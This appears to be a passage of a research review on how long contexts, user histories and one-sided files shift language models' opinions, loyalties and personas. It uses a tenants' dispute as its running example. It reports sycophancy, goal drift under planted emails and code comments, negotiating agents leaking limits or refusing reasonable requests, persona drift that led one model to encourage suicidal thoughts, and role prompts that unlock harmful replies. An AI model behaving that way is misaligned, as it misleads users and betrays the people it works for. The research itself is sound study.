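Geng and colleagues gave four models excerpts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. With two conservative texts, *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, longer excerpts generally changed more answers, and the share of changed answers was still rising at 80,000 tokens. With two progressive texts, by Jürgen Habermas and Amartya Sen, answers either changed with short excerpts or hardly changed at all.

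If a model already gives mostly progressive answers, a progressive book may soon have few left to change, which would explain the flat curves. The rising curves are harder to interpret because longer excerpts also contain more arguments. Without filler of equal length for comparison, the researchers cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of length. They had also picked texts that produced visible changes, so the curves do not show what a typical text does. The tenants' file, at 120,000 tokens, is 50% longer than the longest excerpt.

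In the persuasion task, by contrast, GPT-5 and Claude changed their stated positions in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer.

### Framing or information?

A book could change a model's answers by giving it relevant information, or by giving it a general way of seeing political questions. Geng and colleagues favour the second explanation because most of the shift remained when they masked the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic.

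The results are too noisy to support that conclusion. Grok changed 70.0% of its answers after reading the full progressive texts. With 10, 50 and 100 sentences blanked out, the figure rose to 73.3%, 76.7% and 83.3%, and with 200 blanked out it fell to 53.4%. DeepSeek's figure for the conservative texts fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, a difference of only three answers, since most of these percentages are based on 30 answers (three texts and ten topics). Answers on these ten topics also seem to have been unusually easy to shift. Grok changed 90% of them after the conservative texts, compared with 34.2% on the full survey.

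The masking also left most of each book in place. An 80,000-word text has roughly 3,000 to 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 removes about 5%. Many of the remaining sentences may still be relevant to the question without resembling it. For example, a passage on the duty to preserve inherited institutions gives a reason to keep the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the American president, even if it never mentions elections.

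Claude changed 43.2% of its answers after reading Scruton and 41.2% after Kirk, both works of political philosophy, but only 25.5% after *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, which is full of specific proposals. GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern, changing 17.6%, 21.5% and 31.4%. Claude may therefore have been influenced more by a general outlook and GPT-5 more by concrete positions, though three books are too few to settle this.

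It is easier to change the framing without changing the facts in a short prompt. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers varied each question's contested terms and built-in assumptions. Both multiple-choice and free-text answers shifted towards the position the wording implied. A loaded term adds almost no information, so this is better evidence for an effect of framing than the masking experiment. It suggests that using "the freeze-out" in a question could shift a model's answer about the heating, but it doesn't show how much 300 pages of such terms would add.

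The grammar and tone of a claim matter as well. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 false statements, such as that London is the capital of France, and put each into 19 wordings. They then asked 16 models, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, whether the false statement was true and whether the correct one was. Only facts that a model had known beforehand counted. The researchers calculated how often models followed the context:

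context-following rate = answers that agree with the context / (answers that agree with the context + answers that agree with prior knowledge)

Models followed a claim more often than average when it was phrased as a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), written in formal language or in the tone people use with children, or accompanied by an appeal to authority or emotional pressure. They followed it less often when it was hedged, phrased as a question, or reported as somebody's belief. A few of these results are harmless. For example, a model that answers "yes" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may just be accepting the supposition.

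So in the tenants' case, "the association believes the landlord caused the delay" should influence a model less than the bare statement that he caused it. This also complicates the retelling test described earlier, because a surveyor's report is not a neutral version of the letters. It is formal and comes from an apparent authority, so a model might accept its claims more readily than the association's.

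Larger models mostly followed false claims less often than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models less often than base models. Geng, by contrast, writes on AIhub that more capable models often show larger belief shifts. The type of question may explain the difference. A large model has usually learned the capital of France firmly, but a survey question about rent control has no correct answer to fall back on. Geng's claim is also only partly true of the models in the reading experiment, since GPT-5 changed fewer answers than Claude and Grok.

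Models can also err by rejecting a claim instead of reporting it. If a user says "I believe that X" and then asks what they believe, the correct answer is X, whether or not X is true. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) found that ten open-weight models often checked whether X was true instead, and were then less accurate at reporting false beliefs. Accuracy was 50 points higher for true claims than for false ones when the user said "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower for true claims when the user said "I seriously doubt". Telling the models not to check facts narrowed the gap. A good assessment of the tenants' dispute has to state the association's view accurately without adopting it.

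### Summaries that change the source's tone

Models' summaries often differ in sentiment from their sources, which suggests that models don't simply take over the attitude of whatever they read. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had models summarise product reviews and news interviews, then used GPT-4o-mini to label the sentiment of each source and summary. The labels differed in 21.86% of cases. The first models they tested were small or old, but newer ones did no better. Gemma 3 27B changed the sentiment of 41.9% of the interviews and 26.5% of the reviews, and a small Qwen3 model changed 45.9% and 27.8%.

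A peer reviewer objected that many texts mix praise and criticism, but the method gives each text only one label. A summary of a mixed review could therefore get a different label from the review without misrepresenting it. The researchers call the result a framing change, but sentiment is closer to what this report calls register. An assessment could drop the association's anger and still treat the landlord's conduct as the only question, as the sober example about the nineteen days did.

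The study also measured whether summaries favoured the beginning of the source, counting a summary as biased if it resembled the opening clearly more than the middle. This happened in 5.94% of cases in the original tests and in 13.0% to 23.7% with the newer models. Not every such case is a fault, because an opening often deserves more space, particularly in an interview. But if a file opens with the association's account of the dispute, that account would have an advantage.

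These findings limit what we can conclude about assessments from the reading experiment. Geng and colleagues scored the models' survey answers and actions but did not examine how faithfully the models summarized the books. A model might summarize Kirk in an even tone and still answer the next survey question as Kirk would.

### When is a change of opinion a fault?

Geng ends the article on AIhub by asking which of a model's beliefs should change with experience and which should stay fixed. For factual questions there is a standard answer, Bayes' theorem:

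odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a model starts by giving a 50% chance that the flats fell below 15 degrees. Dated readings from thirty flats might be 20 times as likely if this is true as if it is false, which would raise the probability to about 95%. A letter that only complains of the cold is weaker evidence, because an association in a rent dispute might well write one even if the flats were warmer. If the letter is only 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true, the probability rises to about 55%. The letter's angry tone should matter only as evidence of how cold the flats were.

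*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. The study covered only models that had not gone through post-training, so the result may not hold for a chat assistant that has read a long file.

Political survey questions are harder to judge by this standard, because whether to support a wealth tax depends on values as well as facts. A person who changes their mind after reading Rawls may have been persuaded by a good argument. But most of the 14 texts are famous, and the models had very probably seen them, or many discussions of them, in pre-training. If so, rereading a text gave a model few new arguments, and learning does not easily explain an average shift of 37 points in Grok's ratings. The tenants' file is different, because the model has never seen it and ought to learn from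 it.

A researcher could test whether a model weighs arguments or follows its context by having it read two opposing books, such as Kirk's and Marx's, in both orders. A model that weighs arguments should give roughly the same answers either way. If its answers favour whichever book it read last, it is following the context. Geng and colleagues had the models read one text at a time and questioned them immediately afterwards, so their results do not show how long a shift lasts or whether an opposing text would reverse it.

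A model should still change its view when the text gives it good reason to. BeliefTrack, a test listed on OpenTrain, distinguishes three mistakes: dropping a view that should stand, keeping one that should change, and being swayed by irrelevant material. The mediator's model might drop the landlord's side of the dispute because nobody argues it in the letters, fail to conclude from thirty thermometers that the flats were cold, or let the association's anger about the boiler affect its answer on whether tenants may withhold rent.

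## Do models come to take the side of the people they work with or read about?

Loyalty concerns whose interests a model's answers serve, so a model's opinions can shift without it taking anyone's side. In the tenants' case, loyalty could go wrong in three ways. The model might agree that the landlord is at fault just because the mediator mentioned suspecting it. It might favour the association because it has read 300 pages of the association's letters. Or, if it is handling the mediator's correspondence as an agent, it might stop looking for a settlement and start pursuing the rent freeze that the association demands in its letters. Researchers have studied agreement with users at length and changes of goal in a few experiments, but they have hardly studied whether models favour the people whose writing they read.

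### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than the facts warrant. Most tests of it use short questions with no history. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges put their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, each in one long conversation. These conversations averaged 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then gave them to several models as context for new questions.

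The researchers distinguished two forms of sycophancy, one of which, agreement sycophancy, is excessive agreement or flattery. To measure it, they took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all cases where the forum had decided that they did. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it did not even hint that the user was at fault. Besides the full histories, the researchers tried memory profiles, which are short summaries of the user like the notes many chatbots keep.

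| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's history | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |

GPT 5.1 was steady, but even without any context it found no fault with the user in 41% of its answers. The large effect of the profiles may come partly from the accompanying prompt, which told the model to personalise its answers. Conversations unrelated to the user also raised agreement, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama, so some of the increase doesn't depend on who the user is. The estimates are also less certain than they appear in the table. In the regression as the researchers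 write it, the main figure describes participants who were neither men nor liberals, only eight of the 38. They found no significant differences by gender or politics, but a sample of this size could easily miss them.

Perspective sycophancy means answering from the user's inferred point of view without being asked to. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without a student's history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, from 1 to 4. History alone made no significant difference. The models were also asked to guess each student's politics. When students called the guess very accurate, they rated the explanations about a quarter to half a point higher than when the model declined to guess. But the same students rated both the guesses and the explanations, so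 a student who felt understood may have been more generous with both.

A larger experiment separated the effect of information about the user from the effect of the amount of text. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only unwarranted agreement, so confirming a true claim did not count against a model. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user directly before the question raised such agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, and 32,000 tokens of science and coding questions lowered the rate slightly. Personal conversation raised it by about two points, even when the conversation was someone else's.

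### How training can reward agreement

In one common form of post-training, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r, usually by assuming that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. If people pick the more agreeable reply slightly more often, agreeable replies get slightly higher scores, and training makes the model more likely to agree with users whether or not they are right.

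Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three collections of such choices. In one, a set of crowdworker judgments published by Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. If the replies differed only in agreeableness, the formula would give the more agreeable one a reward advantage of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35. In a collection built to represent people from five countries, there was almost no such preference. The researchers stress that people often preferred agreement where the user was right. Still, when users of the website Chatbot Arena made invalid moral claims, the more agreeable reply won 23 percentage points more often than it lost.

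Human approval cannot be the whole cause, because much of the behaviour appears before models are trained on preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reports three sycophancy tests on three small open models after each stage of training. Models that had only learned to imitate example replies were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The example replies may have come from models trained on human preferences, in which case human approval would already have influenced the models indirectly.

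Automated judges can reward agreement too. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for "social harmony", the rules favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on rules for 20 such values and on rules for their opposites. Unwarranted agreement was 39.9% after training on the first set and 36.9% after training on the second.

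### Does it matter that the claim comes from the user?

If models agree in order to please, they should agree less when the user cannot see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. They added a false claim to exam questions that a model had answered correctly, and told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The claim had a similar effect in both cases. The models also followed false claims from other sources, and followed an expert or a reference work far more often than the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer.

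Models still favor the user somewhat. They followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and *BASIL* (2025) found the same with a different measure. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found more sycophancy when opinions were worded in the first person than in the third. In such prompts, "I" is nearly always the user. The tenants' letters use "we" on every page, but the tenants are not the user, and these experiments don't show whether the effect comes from the first-person wording or from the speaker being the user.

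### Siding with the authors of a file

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model that reads a long file from one party to a dispute then serves that party's interests when it works for someone else. Geng and colleagues measured something different, models' political opinions after reading. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) comes closer. It found that models given the role of defence attorney wrote summaries of criminal cases that favoured facts helpful to the defendant. But the researchers had assigned that role, so favouring the defendant was part of the task, and the differences were small.

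A tester could adapt the design of *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over when to wash the dishes. Each dispute appears four times, with either side as the user's and in either order, which makes 240 prompts. In a test of the mediator's problem, the user would belong to neither side, and the author of the file would vary instead. One version would contain 300 pages from the association, and the other would contain 300 pages from the landlord. Both would include the same facts, with equal numbers of damaging facts about each side at similar depths.

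Suppose each file contains ten facts that damage the tenants and ten that damage the landlord. For each assessment, the tester calculates

d = share of tenant-damaging facts left out − share of landlord-damaging facts left out

After reading the association's file, the model leaves out four facts that damage the tenants and one that damages the landlord, so d = 0.3. After reading the landlord's file, it leaves out two that damage the tenants and three that damage the landlord, so d = −0.1. Half the difference between these scores, 0.2, is the tilt towards whoever wrote the file. Their average, 0.1, is a standing tilt towards tenants, which the model may have had before it read anything. We couldn't separate the two tilts using only one of the files.

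The test would also need the controls described earlier. It should include decisions, such as proposing a sum for compensation, as well as prose, because a model can mention every fact and still favor one side in its decision.

### Exchanging one goal for another

Goal drift, an agent's departure from the goal it was given, is easier to measure because actions leave a record. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt told them either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. They then received news articles and stakeholder emails that argued for the opposite goal but didn't order them to change. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score is 0.2.

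When the prompt stated the goal plainly, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if told to seek profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if told to cut emissions. Calling it their "one and only" goal reduced drift significantly. Emails worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, for example towards pensioners who depended on the fund. The tenants' letters about cold flats and rising rents make a similar appeal.

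Newer models mostly withstood the same pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when a model took over a session in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted, it often continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the share-trading tests. In another test, the researchers rewrote the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on with the old one. Results also varied by task, and most models recovered from an inherited session in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first.

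Text that a model reads while working can also lead it to break its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a rule and planted comments in the code that argued against it. When the rule was to pass on user records without anonymising them, GPT-5 mini obeyed until the comments appealed to privacy, then broke the rule almost every time. It hardly ever broke the opposite rule, to anonymise the records, when comments argued for more useful data. Grok Code Fast 1 showed the opposite tendency. However, some of the comments posed as notices from the legal department, and a careful employee might also stop and ask after reading one. If the agents made a mistake, it was to act on the notice without asking whether its author had the authority to change the rule.

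### Is "loyalty" more than a figure of speech?

In law, an agent acts for a principal and owes that person loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies this duty to AI agents, so the principal should get the benefits of what the agent does. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns the duty into a check of the log to confirm that the agent never committed its principal to terms worse than the principal's limit. *Loyal Agents* (2026) adds that the agent must keep the principal's private information from the other side and resist manipulative content. A tester can apply these definitions literally to a program because none of them requires the agent to feel attached to anyone.

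Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, used such a definition to test 13 models that negotiated for one person while talking to another. In one example, a car seller's agent tells a buyer the seller's lowest price simply because the buyer asks. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of cases. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing reasonable requests from the person they represented, which also serves that person badly. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind.

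By this standard, sycophancy is a failure of loyalty. If a model only agrees with a mediator, the mediator may take a mistaken suspicion into the meeting, where the landlord's solicitor will correct it. Agreement also doesn't mean that a model has chosen a side. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test in which a model is given each party's account of the same conflict in turn. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong contradicts itself and is loyal to neither.

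Loyalty between people usually means more than this, because a loyal friend stands by a particular person even when a more credible person disagrees. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested did roughly the reverse on factual questions, favoring a better source over the user's claim. So "loyalty" here describes whose interests a model's answers and actions serve, and there is little evidence for anything more.

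### A partisan, or a prediction of one?

One could object that even this claim is too strong, because a model that leaves out the key after 300 pages of the association's letters may only be predicting what the association's secretary would write next. Part of Arike and colleagues' evidence fits this objection. When they replaced an agent's earlier replies with random text, most agents drifted more as the random text accumulated. An agent cannot side with random text, so these agents were continuing a pattern, although the researchers call this result only suggestive.

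In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied models playing historical figures such as Darwin. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. Instructions and example dialogues changed what the models said, but the probes still mostly classified statements that Darwin believed and science has since rejected as false. These statements registered as less clearly false than comparable claims Darwin would have rejected, so the role did have some effect on the activations. However, the probes measure only truth, and a model can register a fact as true and still leave it out of what it writes.

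The two readings predict the same thing when the model writes something the secretary might have written. A tester could distinguish them by giving the model tasks the secretary would never do. With the file still in its context, the model would list every fact that damages the association, then draft the landlord's case, then propose a settlement by filling in a form with a box for each amount. If the model mentions the key in both the list and the landlord's case, and proposes fair amounts, then it was only continuing the letters earlier. If it still omits the key and proposes amounts that favour the tenants in every format, imitation of the letters does not explain the result.

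A defender of the objection could answer that the model is now predicting a partisan assistant instead of a partisan secretary. That may be true, and it raises the question of which character is speaking. But the model would then act the same way whether it is partisan itself or predicting an assistant that is. Arike and colleagues similarly follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals to an agent where this helps to predict what it does, without making claims about its inner states. For the mediator, a settlement that favours the tenants is equally unfair in either case.

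## Why does training as an assistant not hold a model in place?

Post-training teaches a model to answer as a helpful assistant, but after a long session or after reading a one-sided file, it may answer as someone else would. One explanation is that a model learns in pre-training to infer what kind of author is writing, and post-training does not remove that ability. On this account, post-training makes the Assistant persona by far the most likely speaker at the start of a conversation, and the text that follows counts as evidence for or against that persona.

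### Working out who is writing

*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) demonstrates the idea in an artificial setting by training a model entirely on sequences from invented languages, with a new language for every sequence. The model received no description of the language, so it had to infer the language from the tokens so far to predict the next one well. The best possible predictor does this by Bayes' theorem. It weights each possible language by how well that language explains the text, then takes the weighted average of the languages' predictions. As the text gets longer, the weight concentrates on the language that generated it.

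Something similar should happen with human authors. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a model that has only been pre-trained has no default personality and mimics the author of whatever text it receives.

The first assistants relied on a model's tendency to continue the pattern in its context. Marks and colleagues describe how researchers in 2021 turned a pre-trained model into a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen example conversations before the user's message. Post-training makes the examples unnecessary, but Marks and colleagues think it works in much the same way, by supplying evidence about who the Assistant is. They point to models that became hostile in general after training on insecure code. Someone who slips security holes into a program is probably not a well-meaning assistant. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training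 dialogues asked for insecure code, because complying with such a request is not a sign of ill will.

Marks and colleagues also report that some directions in a model's activations correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and that training data, system prompts and examples in the context all shift the model along these directions. If training and context act on the same internal representations, context can change traits that training established.

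The mathematics behind this account is narrower than the account itself. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the original result concerns an ideal predictor and text from simple random processes that are easy enough to tell apart. The result doesn't prove that a chat model reads an ordinary prompt this way, so that question has to be settled by experiment.

### Starting odds and evidence

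Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the account into a formula and tested it on chat models. They asked how the odds that a model answers as a particular character change as its context fills with examples of that character:

log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model answers in character. N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds before the first one, which is negative if the character is unlikely. The scale factor γ measures how much evidence the examples supply. The discount α is between 0 and 1, and the higher it is, the less each later example adds. If α is 0, every example counts equally.

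As an example, we use the invented values b = −6, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. N^(1−α) is then the square root of N, so 100 examples give log odds of −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1. Log odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L), which is 0.27 here. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a character that starts out more likely, with b = −3.

| Examples | Log odds (b = −6) | Probability (b = −6) | Probability (b = −3) |
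|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 36 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 100 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 144 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 196 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.999 |

The new character becomes the likelier one when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With b = −6, this is 12² = 144 examples, and with b = −3 it is 6² = 36, so halving the initial disadvantage cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter. The table also shows why a change in behaviour can look sudden even though the evidence accumulates smoothly. The first 36 examples raise the probability by only about five percentage points, while going from 100 to 196 examples raises it by 46.

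Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on three small chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The context held up to 128 exchanges in which a user asked whether a statement was something the assistant would say, and the assistant answered yes or no as, for example, a psychopath or a moral nihilist would. Half the statements in each set called for a yes and half for a no, so a model couldn't match the character by repeating the most common answer. Simple copying of words therefore does not explain the results.

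The researchers also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the character, a technique called steering. In the formula, steering adds a fixed amount to b, so a push towards the character should reduce the number of examples needed, and it did. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted the formula on some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's behaviour at others. Predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average, and predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97.

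These fits are close, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. The researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they had not used to fit it, but not on longer contexts, so the results do not show that it still works far beyond 128 examples. They fitted it to averages, and individual answers may vary a good deal from those. They also picked characters that models take on within 128 examples. A good fit does not prove that a model calculates anything like Bayes' theorem internally, since another mechanism could produce the same S-shaped curve.

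The formula also doesn't explain where b comes from. Bigelow and colleagues estimated b from the finished models' behaviour and did not compare it with b in the same models before post-training. Their results therefore don't show whether post-training made b strongly negative, although this is plausible because post-training suppresses several of the characters they chose.

### From yes-or-no questions to a file of letters

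To apply the formula to the tenants' dispute, we must decide what counts as an example. With the invented values and b = −6, the probability of a partisan character is 0.93 if each of the 300 pages counts as an example, but 0.11 if the pages make up 60 letters and each letter counts as one. Nobody seems to have measured γ and α for documents, so we cannot use the formula to predict after how many pages a model would start siding with the association.

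Every answer in the experiment's context also fitted the target character. The association's file is more mixed, with angry letters but also dry minutes that record the locked boiler room. In the researchers' derivation, examples that fit the other character count against the target. If a quarter of 196 examples did so, the net evidence would be half as large, and the probability would be 0.08 instead of 0.73. The researchers did not test such mixtures, or cases with more than two possible characters.

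A more basic difference is who wrote the text in the context. In the experiment, the context showed the assistant itself answering in character, which is direct evidence of how it will answer next, whereas the tenants' letters are evidence about the tenants. Neutral assistants also receive one-sided files, so receiving one is only weak evidence that the assistant is partisan. If partisan assistants received such files twice as often as neutral ones, then by Bayes' theorem the whole file would double the odds of a partisan assistant, from about 1:400 to about 1:200. An ideal reasoner would learn a great deal about the boiler from the file and keep writing as a neutral assistant.

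The account therefore explains some kinds of drift better than others. It fits the agents that Menon and colleagues studied, which often continued in the wrong direction after taking over a session from a model that had already drifted, because the misguided actions in those sessions appeared as the assistant's own. To explain why reading a text is enough to change a model's answers, we also have to assume that models partly confuse the author of the text with the speaker of the reply. Liu and Chu's survey test gives some reason to think so, because a stranger's statement about neighbours changed the models' answers about family. Once a model has written one slanted paragraph for the mediator, that paragraph is direct evidence about the assistant, like the actions in the sessions Menon and colleagues studied.

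### Where the Assistant sits among other characters

Bigelow and colleagues studied characters one at a time. *The Assistant Axis* compared 275 characters inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to find what distinguishes the Assistant from the rest.

The roles ranged from editor and lawyer to ghost and leviathan. For each role, the researchers asked 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", under each of five system prompts, which produced 1,200 replies. Another model judged whether each reply expressed the role, and the researchers dropped those that didn't. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one vector, or list of numbers, for the role. They did the same for replies in which the model answered as itself.

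The Assistant Axis is the difference between two averages:

v = (average activations as the Assistant) − (average activations in fully played roles)

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto v, or how far they extend in that direction. A high value means the model is processing the conversation much as it does when it answers as the Assistant, while a low value means its processing is more like that of a model playing a part.

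We could draw such a line between any two sets of replies, so the researchers also checked whether this one matches a major difference between the characters. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction had characters such as bards and tricksters at one end and reviewers, analysts or consultants at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 across all the roles, the Assistant was 0.03 from the reviewers' end. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle. The Assistant Axis pointed much the same way as the main direction, so the characters these models represent apparently differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant.

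Much of this arrangement exists before post-training. When the researchers ran the replies through the pre-trained version of Gemma, they found almost the same main directions. They then steered two pre-trained models towards the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely out of helpful people in the training texts, and later added facts about it, such as that it is an AI.

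The models could also still play the other characters. When the researchers prompted Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant end, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, theatrical prose.

### What moved the models in conversation

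Steering is an artificial intervention, so the researchers also looked for drift in ordinary conversations. They had three other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. The models under test had no system prompt.

In coding and writing, the models moved slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy and philosophy, all three drifted far towards the role-playing end of the axis, whichever model played the user. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. The researchers could prevent such replies with activation capping, which keeps a model's position on the axis from falling below a set level.

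They then tested how well the content of the user's latest message predicts the model's position in its next reply. It accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position from the previous reply (R² of 0.10).

The gap between these figures suggests that each message largely determines the model's position afresh, rather than pushing it from wherever it was. If each message acted as a push, it should predict the change in position well. If it sets the position afresh, the change also depends on the message before, so the latest message alone predicts it poorly, which fits the results better. A model talking about grief at turn 12 would then be far from the Assistant end mainly because of what the user has just said, and less because of the eleven turns before.

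This fits poorly with a formula in which evidence accumulates, although the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. As the researchers note, the latest message is a product of the conversation. A user who has confided in a model for eleven turns writes a different message from one who has just arrived, so the message already reflects part of the history. A cleaner test would insert the same technical question at turn 2 and turn 12 of a therapy conversation. If the model's replies were equally close to the Assistant end of the axis, the history would have had no effect on the model's position along it.

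Bounded tasks kept models near the Assistant end, and a request for a neutral assessment is a bounded task, so on this evidence the mediator's model should stay there too. But the researchers did not give their models long documents, and a model's views or loyalties can change without the model moving along this axis.

### What the axis does not measure

The axis measures how far a model is from the Assistant, but not which character it has moved towards. The angel and demon roles were about equally far away, though demon led to more harmful replies. In the tenants' case, the more likely problem is that a model loses its neutrality but hardly moves on the axis. Lawyer was among the 50 roles near the Assistant end that the researchers picked for a separate test, so a model that argued the association's case in a lawyer's calm, orderly prose might stay close to the Assistant.

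The researchers found that the components of persona space accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. The rest probably reflects the replies' subject matter and sentence structure. It could well include some of what this report calls framing, but nobody appears to have looked for it there.

Even a change of register need not depend on the axis. Ding and colleagues found that a long coding session had moved Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant end. When they steered it back with increasing strength, its position recovered smoothly, but it did not go back to sounding like the Assistant. They tested one model at one layer, and a different intervention might have restored its manner of answering.

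The axis may also depend on the language. *The Assistant Axis* used English prompts. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extended the method with translated prompts and found that the persona differs across languages. Measurements along the English axis might therefore be unreliable when a model is working through a file in Turkish.

### A loose tether

The researchers conclude that post-training steers a model towards one region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. The model tends to answer as the Assistant when nothing in the context suggests another character. The tether is loose because the other characters are still in the parameters, and a short text can bring one out. When a system prompt told the three models to play a character likely to comply, they gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of harmful requests, compared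 with 0.5% to 4.5% without that prompt.

Some looseness is useful because a model that helps the association write letters must be able to sound like an angry tenant. Training that removed every voice but the assistant's would also remove this ability and the model's grasp of how tenants think, which the mediator needs too. The difficulty is getting a model to use what it knows about a character without answering as that character.

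Some evidence also suggests that the Assistant keeps a special status while a model plays someone else. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), researchers asked models in various roles whether they had written a given text. They also measured how uncertain the model was about each next token of the text, both as the Assistant and in the role. The difference between the two measurements closely predicted the model's answers, with a correlation of −0.88 across ten roles. The researchers suggest, only as a plausible hypothesis, that a model in a role decides whether a text is its own partly by comparing itself with the Assistant. If so, a model that has drifted can still use the Assistant as a standard of comparison.

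### Is the Assistant an unfinished character?

In *the void*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2025) attributes the problem to the incomplete character that developers asked models to play. When developers first wanted a helpful AI assistant, none existed, so the training texts contained no records of one for a model to imitate. The developers specified a few traits, chiefly that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, and left the rest open. But the model needed the rest of the character to produce particular words.

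The model therefore fills the gaps with whatever seems to fit. The next step of the argument, summarised in *Jan's Shortform*, is that text about AI systems, including the early chatbots, ends up in later training data, and the next generation of models learns from it what an AI is like.

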